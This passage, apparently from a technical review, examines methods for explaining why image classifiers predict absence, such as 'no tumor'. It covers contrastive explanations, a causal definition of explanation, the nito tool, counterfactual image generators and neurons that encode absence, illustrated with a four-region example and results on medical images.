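Their successor method, CEM-MAF, works with attributes such as makeup on a face or the darkness of a skin lesion. For each attribute i, a function g_i gives a higher number when there is more of it. An image generator produces a changed image x′, and the search penalizes any attribute that decreases:

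γ Σ_i max[ g_i(x) − g_i(x′), 0 ]

Other terms limit the number of added attributes, change the predicted class, and keep x′ close to x. Because x′ comes from a generator trained on real images, it should look realistic.

The researchers tried this on photographs of skin lesions, with a network that sorted them into seven types. No one had labeled the attributes, so the researchers used a variational autoencoder to learn them and selected ten dimensions related to size, roundness, darkness and border. The network classified one lesion as a melanoma because it was not rounder. If it had been, the network would have classified it as a nevus (a mole). This fits the tendency of melanomas to be asymmetrical. The network classified another lesion as a benign keratosis rather than a melanoma because it was not darker.

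These explanations are much easier to read than a few changed pixels, but it is still hard to see what "absent" means. The reported additions include both "darker" and "lighter", and both "rounder" and "more oval", so a change in either direction can count as adding something. The rule is also enforced only by a penalty, so the search can break it, and one explanation of a face removed the person's bangs. All seven skin classes are kinds of lesion, so the test included no predictions of absence.

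CEM and CEM-MAF can both run on small grayscale pictures of clothes. On these, CEM often changed the class by altering a few pixels in a way people would hardly notice. For a pair of trousers, CEM found no pertinent negative, while CEM-MAF turned the trousers into a coat by adding sleeves and fabric between the legs.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, reports a study in which 200 online participants who worked in information technology rated explanations of face classifications. CEM-MAF had a slight advantage over LIME and Grad-CAM, mainly because of the pertinent negatives. These were presented as text, while the other explanations were highlighted images that participants had to interpret, so the preference may have been partly for text over images. The attributes were also not always reliable. The classifier for "oval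 face", which appears in several explanations, was only 63.7% accurate.

### Use in medicine

*An Explainable Approach to Parkinson's Diagnosis Using the Contrastive Explanation Method* (Balikci Cicek, Kucukakcali and colleagues, 2025) applied CEM to a prediction of absence. Its data came from brain MRI scans of 39 people with Parkinson's disease and 40 without. The network used age and 16 brain volumes, such as that of the hippocampus, rather than the images themselves. It reached 94.1% accuracy in cross-validation on an augmented version of the data.

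For one person, the network predicted "no Parkinson's" with 98.2% confidence. The pertinent negative included a caudate nucleus larger by 2.7 standard deviations and a putamen larger by 2.1, both deep in the brain, as well as larger ventricles. The researchers interpret these changes as consistent with the disease. Larger ventricles fit a loss of brain tissue, but a larger putamen does not, and the researchers also cite studies in which the putamen is smaller in people with Parkinson's.

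The add-only rule may be responsible. If the software treated a low volume as "nothing here", it could only enlarge structures, so it couldn't have proposed the shrinkage a neurologist would expect. The network may also have learned a false pattern from a small dataset. In either case, the explanation describes what would change this network's output, and a clinician shouldn't read it as a list of symptoms the patient lacks.

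Applying CEM to full-size scans would also raise practical problems. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) says the method requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. With the original paper's settings, the search takes 9,000 steps per explanation, even for a digit of 28 × 28 pixels. An autoencoder trained mostly on healthy scans might also penalize a realistic tumor as an unfamiliar shape, steering the search away from the tumor it should find.

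*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) takes a related approach that uses words and phrases instead of pixels. The researchers compiled a bank of concepts from radiological findings and added more with ChatGPT. When a classifier labels an X-ray "No Finding", their method changes the image's internal representation until the classifier predicts a disease, then reports the concepts that contributed most. These are close to the pertinent negatives a radiologist might list, and the researchers found that the top concepts agreed with radiologists' evaluation. But the method has no add-only rule. Its concepts also don't include locations, so a clinician can't tell where in the lungs the missing finding would have to be.

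## A causal definition of explaining "no tumor"

A pertinent negative describes what someone would have to add to a scan to change the prediction. Radiologists who report "no tumor" also rely on what is already in the scan, because healthy tissue rules out a tumor in the same place. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's 2016 general definition of explanation covers both parts without a special provision for absence. ReX computes explanations using a simplified version of this definition.

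### Causes in a classifier

The definition uses a causal model M, which is a set of variables and equations that connect them. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the values of the others, called endogenous variables. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. To test a causal claim, we set some endogenous variables X to chosen values x, ignoring their equations, and recalculate the rest. We write (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ to mean that the statement φ is true in context u after this change.

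In an image classifier, the endogenous variables are the pixels and the output. The context determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the output, so each context corresponds to one image. A probability distribution over contexts is therefore a distribution over images.

This model assumes that changing one pixel leaves the others as they were. Chockler and Halpern make this assumption for simplicity but consider it untrue in general, because an image with a cat's ear in one place should have a cat's eye below it. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) defend it in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, arguing that covering the ear does not change the pixels of the eye. The two positions are compatible because the first is about how images arise and the second is about what happens when software edits them. But an edited scan can combine pixels in ways that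 no patient's scan would.

Let φ be the statement that the classifier outputs "no tumor". The pixel values X = x are an actual cause of φ in an image if they meet three conditions:

1. The image has these pixel values, and φ is true.
2. Some other values x′ for the same pixels would make φ false, possibly while other variables W stay at their actual values w. Formally, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
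3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The definition includes W to handle backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Her throw still counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. If pixels are independent, W has no effect, and an actual cause is a minimal set of pixels that one could change to get a different output.

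In the four-region classifier, we can treat each region as a variable. Each region of the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is an actual cause of "no lesion" by itself, because raising its value above 0.5 would change the output. In the positive image, only region 1 is a cause of "lesion". If regions 1 and 2 both had lesions, neither would be a cause alone, because removing one lesion would leave the other. The two regions together would be the cause.

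### From causes to explanations

An explanation should also be enough to produce the output. Halpern calls X = x a sufficient cause of φ if:

1. The image has these pixel values, and φ is true.
2. At least one pixel in X is part of an actual cause of φ, perhaps together with pixels outside X.
3. Setting X to x makes φ true in every context.
4. No smaller part of X meets the first three conditions.

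Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definition with an election in which a candidate needs only one vote from three voters. If A votes for the candidate, A's vote is a sufficient cause of the victory, whatever the others do. They don't discuss a defeat, but under the same definition its only sufficient cause is that all three voters abstained.

The four-region classifier has the same structure. The 0.9 in region 1 of the positive image is a sufficient cause of "lesion". For the negative image, the only sufficient cause of "no lesion" consists of the values of all four regions, since any region left out could contain a lesion in another image. The definition therefore gives the result that the multiple-instance rule requires, without using a diseased fill.

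Such an explanation would also show if the classifier ignored a region. If the classifier registered 0 for region 4 on every image, the values of regions 1 to 3 would be enough for "no lesion", so the explanation would omit region 4. A reader who knew that lesions could occur there would notice the omission.

The third condition is very demanding, because "every context" means every possible image. Halpern's definition of an explanation relaxes this to every image in a chosen set K. Chockler and colleagues describe K for ReX and related tools as all the partly covered copies of one image. With a fill of 0, all such copies of the negative image give "no lesion". Halpern's definition excludes the empty set, because an explanation must contain part of an actual cause, but any single region would then qualify, which is hardly more informative than the empty set. K therefore has to include images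 with lesions.

The definition also has a probabilistic form, which allows exceptions. X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) if

Pr(some pixel in X is part of an actual cause of φ | X = x and φ) ≥ α

Pr([X ← x]φ) ≥ β

and no smaller part of X meets both bounds. At least one image in K must have both the values x and the output φ. The first probability covers only the images that already have these pixel values and this output. The second covers all of K, after we have set the pixels in X to x in every image.

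Chockler and Halpern apply this to a photograph of a cat, with the cat's head as the explanation. Then β is limited by the share of all images that the classifier would label "cat" if someone pasted the head into them. If the head is small, that share may be tiny. For "no tumor", X would be a set of pixels with healthy values. Pasting them into other scans should nearly always give "no tumor", and changing some of them, perhaps along with other pixels, should give "tumor".

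### Why a rare finding makes explanation too easy

For "no tumor", β can be close to 1 even when the explanation contains nothing useful. Chockler and Halpern point out that fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumor in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any given moment. If 0.5% of the scans in K show a tumor and the classifier is accurate, it outputs "no tumor" for 99.5% of the scans. Copying one healthy pixel into every scan changes almost none of these outputs, so that pixel "suffices" with probability about 0.995.

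The same pixel can have a high α. If it lies somewhere a tumor could be, changing it along with enough of its neighbors would change the classifier's output to "tumor", which makes it part of an actual cause. A single pixel can therefore score well on both measures, although nobody would accept it as a reason to think the brain has no tumor.

A stricter condition for α would not remove the problem. Mothilal and colleagues (2021), whose work Chockler and Halpern build on, require that changing pixels within the explanation be enough to change the output. A single pixel would usually fail this test, but a patch the size of a small tumor could pass it. Its β would still be about 0.995, even though it covers only one of the many places a tumor could be.

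To show how much depends on the population, we give the four-region classifier two sets of images. In both, healthy regions have evidence of 0.1 or 0.2. Each diseased image has evidence of 0.9 in one region, which is equally likely to be any of the four. The table gives the probability of "no lesion" after we set some regions to their values in the negative image.

| Regions set to the negative image's values | Lesions in 0.5% of images | Lesions in 40% of images |
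|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 60% |
| One | 99.625% | 70% |
| Two | 99.75% | 80% |
| Three | 99.875% | 90% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

With β = 0.99, one region is enough in the first population, but the second requires all four. α does not separate these cases, because every region of every negative image is an actual cause.

Chockler and Halpern's proposed remedy is to take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, as in the 40% column, and to set both α and β very close to 1. An explanation of "no tumor" would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites, with values that make a tumor there very improbable.

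How close β needs to be to 1 depends on the number of sites. If 40% of patients have a tumor and it is equally likely to be at any of 100 sites, an explanation with β = 0.95 can leave out 12 of them. The explanation has to cover all 100 only if β is above 0.996.

Chockler and Halpern conclude that only the probability distribution needs to change, not the definition. That is correct, but the explanation depends heavily on the distribution. For the same scan and classifier, the explanation has one region in one population and four in the other. The mix of reference images affects Shapley values similarly, so a reader would need to know the population in either case.

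### Suspicious regions and the radiologist's reasons

A clinician may not want a complete list of cleared sites. Chockler and Halpern relate the two parts of their definition to their example of a radiologist who discusses the most suspicious regions with a colleague. The radiologist's statement that certain pixels can't be part of a tumor corresponds to sufficiency, and the explanation of what would have to look different for there to be a tumor corresponds to the requirement about actual causes.

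Chockler and Halpern offer two ways to make the definition concentrate on suspicious regions. The first is to lower β, so that a minimal explanation includes only enough regions to raise the probability of "no lesion" to β. Suppose that lesions occur in 40% of images and that 55% of the lesions are in region 1, 25% in region 2, 15% in region 3 and 5% in region 4. With β = 0.8, region 1 is a sufficient explanation by itself, because clearing it raises the probability of "no lesion" to 82%. With β = 0.9, regions 1 and 2 together are sufficient, and so are regions 1, 3 and 4. Both sets are minimal, since neither contains the other. Chockler and Halpern would add a rule that picks the set with the fewest pixels.

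But this method selects the places where lesions are common in the population, which may not be those that look suspicious on a particular scan. If the highest reading in a negative image were in region 4, the explanation with β = 0.8 would still be region 1, although a radiologist would probably discuss region 4.

The second way is to restrict K to images in which all the unsuspicious regions are white or some other neutral color. For the negative image, we could set regions 2 to 4 to 0 in every image in K. The explanation would then be the 0.2 in region 1, which is close to what a radiologist might give. However, someone must first decide which regions are suspicious. The choice of neutral color also matters, because white regions might make a classifier output "tumor", since tumors appear light on the MRI scans that Chockler and Halpern have in mind.

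In either version, the explanation consists of pixel values. A radiologist might explain that a bright spot is a blood vessel, but a list of pixel values doesn't contain that medical reason. The definition also concerns the classifier's output, so the pixels that "rule out" a tumor are those that stop the classifier from reporting one. If the classifier misses a tumor, the explanation could include the tumor's own pixels.

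### Why ranking pixels does not find the explanation

Black-box tools such as ReX avoid the exact computation by adding pixels from the top of a ranking. For "no tumor", Chockler and Halpern see no obvious ranking to start from, because a tumor could be anywhere in the brain.

The formal measure of responsibility gives the same tie in the small example. Chockler and colleagues define a variable's responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. Each region of the negative image is an actual cause by itself, so all four have a responsibility of 1. ReX gave all four a responsibility of 0 because it tried only a healthy fill, and a tool can't use either set of scores to rank the regions.

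On a real scan, the exact values might differ. Near a spot that already looks slightly like a tumor, changing fewer pixels might be enough to get "tumor", and those pixels would have a higher responsibility. But Chockler and colleagues note that deciding a pixel's exact responsibility is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large image. Ranking pixels by responsibility would also be of limited use, because a full explanation has to cover every likely site, including the lowest-ranked ones.

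### A net of pixels

Knowledge about tumors allows a simpler explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest covering the scan with a "net" of pixels that could not belong to a tumor. If the gaps in the net are too small for the smallest possible tumor, there can't be a tumor anywhere. On an MRI scan where tumors appear light, the net could consist of small dark gray patches. It would resemble the radiologist's list of checked places, but would cover the whole brain.

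They require the distance between neighboring pixels to be smaller than the smallest tumor. This works for square tumors lined up with the grid, but a round tumor can fit between four neighboring pixels if its diameter is less than √2 times the spacing. To touch every round tumor of diameter D, a square grid therefore needs a spacing of at most D/√2.

In a slice of 240 × 240 pixels where the smallest tumor is 10 pixels across, a spacing of 9 meets the published condition but leaves room for a circle 12.7 pixels across. A randomly placed disc 10 pixels across would miss every pixel of the net about 10% of the time. The correct limit on the spacing is 10/√2, or about 7.07. A spacing of 7 needs up to 35 rows of 35 pixels, for a total of 1,225 pixels, or about 2% of the slice.

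Some tumors are much smaller. *MicroBT*, a method for finding and counting very small brain tumors, comes with separate results for lesions of up to 3 mm and up to 5 mm, which *MicroBT* (2026) describes as clinically motivated thresholds. If each pixel represents 1 mm, the net has to become much denser:

| Smallest tumor | Largest whole-pixel spacing | Pixels in the net | Share of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
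| 10 mm | 7 | 1,225 | 2.1% |
| 5 mm | 3 | 6,400 | 11.1% |
| 3 mm | 2 | 14,400 | 25% |

The relevant tumor size depends on what the net is meant to explain. Chockler and Halpern first refer to the minimal size of a tumor and later to the smallest tumor that the model recognizes. If a classifier recognizes only tumors at least 10 mm across, a spacing of 7 mm may be enough to explain its output "no tumor". The classifier would still miss a 5 mm tumor, which could lie in a gap in the net and go undetected there too.

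The net also may not satisfy the formal definition. To measure β, we would copy the net's dark pixels into scans that contain tumors. A disc-shaped tumor 10 pixels across has about 79 pixels, and a net with a spacing of 7 would darken only one to four of them. Large tumors would lose about 2% of their pixels. A trained network would probably still recognize the tumor, so β would be too low.

The argument for the net depends on the fact that real tumors are light throughout and so could not contain a dark pixel, but the definition tests what the classifier does when software changes only some pixels. The net may be good evidence that a scan has no large, uniformly light tumor, but it doesn't follow that the classifier used this evidence. Bigger patches would hide more of a tumor and might raise β, but the explanation would then cover more of the scan.

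A healthy scan may not contain a perfect net either. If a grid point falls on light but healthy tissue, its brightness can't rule out a tumor, so the net would need a different pixel nearby. The net could also miss a tumor whose dark center covers one of its pixels.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the method depends on the domain. It wouldn't explain why a photograph contains no cat, because cats come in many colors and so do other things. Other knowledge can sometimes help. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest that an explanation of why a seascape contains no cat could leave out the sea, since cats are not marine animals. They had not implemented an algorithm for any of these explanations and described the implementation as ongoing work.

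### nito and its precomputed template

The implementation followed in 2025. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly and colleagues define explanations of absence using actual causality and present an algorithm for computing them, along with a tool called nito. They tested nito on several medical datasets for classifying solid tumors. They also discuss where the implementation departs from the theory, the algorithm's assumptions, and how one might extend it to image classifiers in general.

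nito does the main computation before any patient's scan arrives. From the model and a dataset, it produces an explanation template. When a new scan comes in, the algorithm only projects this template onto it. According to ReX's *Background information*, a page of that tool's documentation, nito's algorithm uses ReX explanations. Like ReX, nito is a black-box tool.

Exact explanations take a lot of computation, so it is sensible to compute a template in advance rather than repeat the work for every patient. A net would suit this approach well, since its spacing depends on the smallest tumor and not on the patient. But it is unclear whether a template that is the same for every patient explains an individual prediction or only describes the classifier.

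Explanations of different negative images will unavoidably share some content. In the four-region example, the explanation of "no lesion" always includes all four regions, because the classifier outputs "no lesion" only if all four are clear. A template with the same four locations is therefore correct for every negative image. Two patients' explanations can still differ in their pixel values, such as (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 0, 0).

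A clinician could not tell from the locations alone how close the classifier came to predicting a tumor. An image with evidence of 0.49 in region 1 would have the same template as the clean image. The marked places would also look the same if software projected the template onto a false negative, or even onto a scan with a positive prediction.

A test that the template could fail would tie it to a particular prediction. Following the definition, one could keep the patient's pixels at the marked places, replace the rest with pixels from various diseased scans, and count how often the classifier still outputs "no tumor". In the four-region example, a template that left out region 4 would fail whenever the replacement had a lesion there. If the classifier still output "no tumor" close to 100% of the time, the marked pixels would be sufficient for this patient's prediction, at least for the replacements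 tried. The test would require new model queries for every patient, which would lose some of the speed of a precomputed template.

The test would not show what change to this scan would turn "no tumor" into "tumor". In 2026, Kelly and colleagues used counterfactual images to show such changes.

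## Turning a healthy scan into one the model calls diseased

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a model to give another output. A common example is a bank's model that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. For a scan that a classifier labels "no tumor", the explanation is a second image, as close as possible to the first, that the classifier labels "tumor".

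Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write this as an optimization problem. If N is the classifier, x the scan and y′ the label we want, the task is to find the image x′ that

minimizes d(x, x′) subject to N(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between two images. In the four-region example, the closest counterfactual to the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has slightly more than 0.5 in region 1. CEM found the same change, but a counterfactual search can also take things away. It therefore has an answer for the positive image too, which is to lower region 1 from 0.9 to 0.5.

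Browne and Swift point out that the same formula describes an adversarial example. In a network that works on raw pixels, the closest image that the network labels "tumor" may differ from the scan only by noise too faint to see. Restricting the change to a few pixels doesn't solve this, because in earlier experiments changing a single pixel usually produced a wrong label. They conclude that a counterfactual explains something only if it changes quantities that mean something to people, such as income, rather than the brightness of one pixel.

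Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by how strictly each must stay close to the original input and by how each relates to the true label. An adversarial example has to fool the classifier, so its new label must be wrong. If a faint change to a healthy scan makes the classifier report a tumor, the altered scan is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. If the classifier had missed a real tumor in the original scan, the same change would correct the label, so the altered scan would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

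### Images from a generator

A second network can draw the changed image to avoid meaningless noise. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) does this for a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator that produces images against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. *GANterfactual* uses a CycleGAN, which has one generator for turning normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and another for the reverse. Training penalizes differences between an original X-ray and the version converted to the other class and back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

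An ordinary CycleGAN takes no account of the classifier. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a penalty for generated images that do not get the intended label. For a normal X-ray x, it is

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

where G(x) is the generated X-ray and C gives the classifier's probabilities for "normal" and "pneumonia". With this penalty, 99.77% of the images generated from normal test X-rays changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 34.58% for an ordinary CycleGAN. In the other direction, from pneumonia to normal, the new method succeeded for 87.19%.

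The target (0, 1) represents complete confidence in pneumonia. The researchers could have chosen (0.49, 0.51), just past the decision boundary, but they wanted changes that non-experts could see. A more confident target requires a much larger change. In the negative image, region 1 would have to rise only to 0.504 for a lesion probability of 51%, but to 0.96 for 99%.

In a study with 118 online participants, people who saw these counterfactual images understood the classifier better than people who saw heatmaps from LIME or LRP. They also reported more satisfaction and trust. Each participant had to predict the classifier's output for 12 X-rays, including three true negatives and three false negatives. The classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays, so it isn't obvious that an explanation should increase trust in it. Only eight participants had experience in health care, so the study is weak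 evidence about clinicians.

More recent generators are mostly diffusion models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, which works on small tiles cut from microscope images of tissue. An encoder compresses each tile into 512 numbers, and a diffusion model can redraw the tile from them. The researchers train a classifier on the same numbers. To produce a counterfactual, MoPaDi shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the target class's logit and redraws the tile. Progressively larger shifts give a series of images from healthy tissue to tumor.

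Three pathologists and a trainee examined such series of colon tissue. As normal tissue turned into tumor, abnormal nuclei and disorganized growth appeared, and cells resembling goblet cells, which produce mucus in a healthy colon, disappeared. In a blinded test on several kinds of tissue, the four raters mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones. *SCALE* (2026) describes another generator for microscope images. Pathologists judged its results more plausible than those of competing methods in 91.7% of blinded comparisons.

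Kelly and colleagues object that these methods explain one black box with another. A generated image depends on the classifier, on what the generator learned about images in general, and on the quirks of the search, and a reader can't separate these influences. In a few of MoPaDi's normal-to-tumor images, for example, the nuclei were not as dark as they should be in a tumor, and the images alone can't show why. Žigutytė and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the generated images, but add that the classifier may have relied more on overall tissue structure than on such details.

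### Building the change from stored explanations

Kelly and colleagues use no generator. Because masking can locate a tumor only if the classifier has found one, they run ReX on positive images in advance and store the sufficient or complete explanations it finds. These supply the pixel values for changing a negative scan:

1. Find the positive image closest to the scan. The researchers measure closeness by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
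2. Fetch that image's stored explanation and list the pixel values in it, sorted and without duplicates.
3. Choose a place to change. By default this is the center of the stored explanation, but a clinician could pick another place.
4. Mark out a small rectangle there and move each pixel in it one step toward the nearest value on the list.
5. Query the classifier. If the label is still negative, move the pixels further, as long as the image stays within a chosen distance of the original.
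6. If no shift works, try again with a larger rectangle.
7. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the patch and return the image. If every rectangle fails, return nothing.

The procedure involves no randomness, so the same scan always gives the same result. It also needs no training beyond that of the classifier.

In the small example, suppose the stored images are the positive image, with 0.9 in region 1, and a second image with 0.9 in region 3 and 0.1 elsewhere. The negative image is 0.70 away from the first and about 0.81 from the second, so the algorithm picks the first. Its explanation is region 1, with the value 0.9. If each step adds 0.1, region 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.6, where the label changes to "lesion". If only the second image were stored, the algorithm would raise region 3 from 0.1 to 0.6, so the explanation would name a different region for the same scan and classifier.

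Kelly and colleagues say that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier has used. This is true of the pixel values but not of their arrangement. ReX finds pixels that are enough for a "tumor" label in their original positions, but the sorted list discards those positions. A gray value from a tumor may also occur in healthy tissue. The classifier's new label shows that the patch works, but not that it works for the same reason as the original tumor did.

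### Results on brain and skin images

The researchers tested each of two classifiers on all the images it had labeled negative, rightly or wrongly. These were 560 brain MRI slices from patients with low-grade glioma and 277 photographs of skin lesions labeled benign. A benign lesion is still visible in the photograph, so the brain slices are the better test of explaining an absence.

A changed image counted as a success if it had a new label and was within a given distance of the original. The researchers used several measures of distance, two of which try to reflect how images look:

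- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal features. It is 0 for identical images and grows as they differ. It agrees better with human judgments of similarity than the other measures do.
- SSIM (Structural Similarity Index Measure) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across the two images. It is 1 for identical images, so the researchers plot 1 − SSIM as the distance. A limit of 0.2 therefore means an SSIM above 0.8.

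The version that uses complete explanations did best at small distances:

| Images | Number tested | Success rate | LPIPS limit | 1 − SSIM limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 560 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 277 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

On the skin images, the success rate was lower even though the LPIPS limit was almost twice as high. Complete explanations are usually larger than sufficient ones, which probably gives the algorithm more pixel values to choose from.

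The comparison included GANterfactual, MoPaDi and a naive method that pastes the whole stored explanation into the scan. Most of GANterfactual's images had the intended label, but they were far from the originals. On the brain slices, the L2 distance between each generated image and its original was greater than the distance between 99% of the pairs of slices in the dataset. On the skin images, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and naive pasting with complete explanations had higher success rates once the limits were loose enough, partly because they could replace much of the picture. In the published examples, naive pasting covered the entire skin lesion.

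This comparison favors a method that stops as soon as the label changes. Mertes and colleagues designed GANterfactual to reach full confidence, so its images are bound to be farther from the original scans. MoPaDi's published version follows a classifier trained on its own 512 numbers, which may put it at a disadvantage in explaining a different classifier. The results support the claim that the new method makes smaller changes, but they don't show that its images are better explanations.

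Kelly and colleagues also measured how much the changed images differed from one another. Images changed by GANterfactual were much more alike than the originals. The researchers take this as evidence that the GAN had learned a simple shortcut and made nearly the same change to every scan. Images changed by their own method varied about as much as the originals, which is not surprising because it alters only a patch.

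They add that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed. If the classifier labels any scan with a certain pattern "tumor", training a generator to get that label rewards it for producing the pattern. The GAN's repetitive images would then reveal a real flaw in the classifier. To test this, one could add the shared pattern alone to new scans and check whether the label changes.

The new method also depends on data, because it can only use values from the stored positive images. If some kinds of tumor or scanner are rare in that set, the algorithm has fewer changes to try. Kelly and colleagues argue that a generator needs far more data, since it has to learn what whole images look like. They leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing a model.

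### Closeness or plausibility

A counterfactual can be close to the original without looking like disease. The table shows four ways to turn the negative image into "lesion" by changing region 1:

| Aim | Evidence in region 1 | Probability of a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Just cross the boundary | 0.51 | 52.5% |
| Move toward a stored value in steps of 0.1 | 0.60 | 73.1% |
| Match the lesion in the positive image | 0.90 | 98.2% |
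| Reach 99% confidence | 0.96 | 99.0% |

The first row is the most informative about the classifier because it shows where the boundary is. But if the lesions in this example typically have evidence of about 0.9, no patient's scan would look like the one in that row. The third row shows what a lesion looks like, but not that a much weaker one would have been enough to change the prediction.

Kelly and colleagues want the first kind of answer. They argue that clinical plausibility matters for modeling a disease but is not needed to audit a classifier, and that realism can even obscure which detail changed the label.

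Other researchers have different users in mind. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a diffusion method for images of the retina and mentions training medical staff and educating patients as uses. It calls for changes that are minimal, realistic and meaningful. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) argues that covering features with preset values gives implausible counterfactuals, and proposes a GAN instead. Realism matters in teaching because a medical student who took a brightened rectangle for an example of a tumor would get a false idea of what tumors look like. Geiger and colleagues also needed realistic counterfactuals, because they used healthy ones as reference images.

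The two aims are hard to combine. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) compares several methods on ordinary image classifiers and reports that those with high success rates tended to make larger changes. It also checks for adversarial noise by blurring the changed image slightly and running the classifier again. If the new label disappears, it probably depended on details too fine to see. The same check would be useful for Kelly and colleagues' patches. A patch that still changed the label after blurring could look nothing like a tumor, but the auditor would know that the classifier was responding to something coarser than pixel noise.

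### A missed tumor

The value of a close counterfactual is easiest to see for a false negative. Kelly and colleagues show a brain slice with a tumor that the classifier missed, an expert's outline of the tumor, and a minimally changed version of the slice that the classifier labels "tumor". A clinician who can see the tumor in the original learns how much the image must change before the classifier reports it. If a slight change is enough, the classifier nearly got it right, but if only a drastic one works, the tumor may be unlike those in its training data.

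By default, the patch's position comes from the closest positive image, so a patch that covers the missed tumor isn't evidence that the classifier responded to anything there. A clinician can run a better test by putting a patch of the same size on the suspicious area and then on ordinary tissue. In the negative image, region 1 needs a slightly smaller change than the other regions. If its 0.2 came from a real lesion, this difference would be the only sign of the lesion.

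Restricting changes to a chosen region can also reveal that a classifier ignores that region. For the faulty classifier that registers 0 for region 4 on every image, no change confined to region 4 would produce "lesion", so the algorithm would return nothing. An engineer could run this test on healthy scans before the classifier had missed any tumor. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, let the user mark the region that a generator may change, because earlier methods spread their changes over the whole image.

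A clinician cannot tell from any of this that a prediction is wrong. The algorithm also changes true negatives so that the model predicts "tumor", and Kelly and colleagues give one success rate for right and wrong predictions together. Separate figures for the size of the change would be useful, because if missed tumors typically needed smaller changes than healthy scans, an unusually small change could be a sign of a missed tumor.

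### Adding, replacing and removing

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) replace a region of an image with a region from a second image of the desired class, choosing the two regions so that the swap pushes the classifier toward that class. Kelly and colleagues consider this earlier method the closest work to their own, but object that it leaves unclear why a particular swap succeeds.

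Hesse and colleagues object more specifically that a swap also deletes whatever was in the region before, so the new content, the loss of the old content, or both may have changed the label. They tested Goyal's method on a small network that detects whether an image contains a green pixel. The method correctly picked out the green pixel as the part to swap, but it could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence for one class, on its absence for the other, or on both.

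The objection would be much weaker if a counterfactual only added content. Raising region 1 of the negative image from 0.2 to 0.6 removes nothing, so the added evidence must have changed the label. Real scans can rarely be changed this way, because a tumor replaces healthy tissue. The colon tiles in MoPaDi lost goblet-like cells as they gained abnormal nuclei, and either change could have altered the classifier's prediction. The patches of Kelly and colleagues remove less because they shift existing pixel values without replacing the whole region, but they still overwrite some of the original content.

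The earlier variant of the four-region classifier shows how this can mislead. Suppose again that region 2 of the negative image contains a benign feature that lowers the lesion logit by 3, to −6.

| Change to region 2 | Logit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the benign feature | −3 | No lesion |
| Raise the evidence to 0.6 and keep the benign feature | −2 | No lesion |
| Paste in a patch with evidence of 0.6 that covers the benign feature | +1 | Lesion |

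In the last row, evidence of 0.6 is enough for "lesion" only because the patch also hid the benign feature. Someone who saw only that row could not tell this, but trying the changes separately reveals it. On a real scan, though, erasing a feature means filling the gap, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the filling may add new content.

If "no tumor" has its own logit, an edit that only adds content to the scan may raise the tumor logit, lower the "no tumor" logit, or do both. The label changes in the same way in each case, so we can't tell from the label alone which logit changed.

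An experiment by Hesse and colleagues on ordinary photographs suggests that both effects occur. For each photograph that a network had classified correctly, they found the internal feature that mattered most for the prediction, then pasted eight small patches that strongly suppress this feature along the photograph's edges. The label changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. When they prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the label changed for 8.2% of the photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the label changes therefore depended on something new that the patches had activated, but suppression alone was sometimes enough.

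## Neurons that respond to what is missing

When Hesse and colleagues pasted patches into photographs, some of the network's predicted labels changed even though the patches could only lower activations inside the network. If a feature lowers a neuron's activation, the neuron is more active when the feature is missing, so a network can use the feature's absence as evidence. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence.

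A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it. The logits are neurons too. Let C be 1 if the image x contains a certain concept and 0 if it does not. Neuron j encodes the absence of that concept in x if

f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])

where f_j is the neuron's activation. A concept here is any family of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts.

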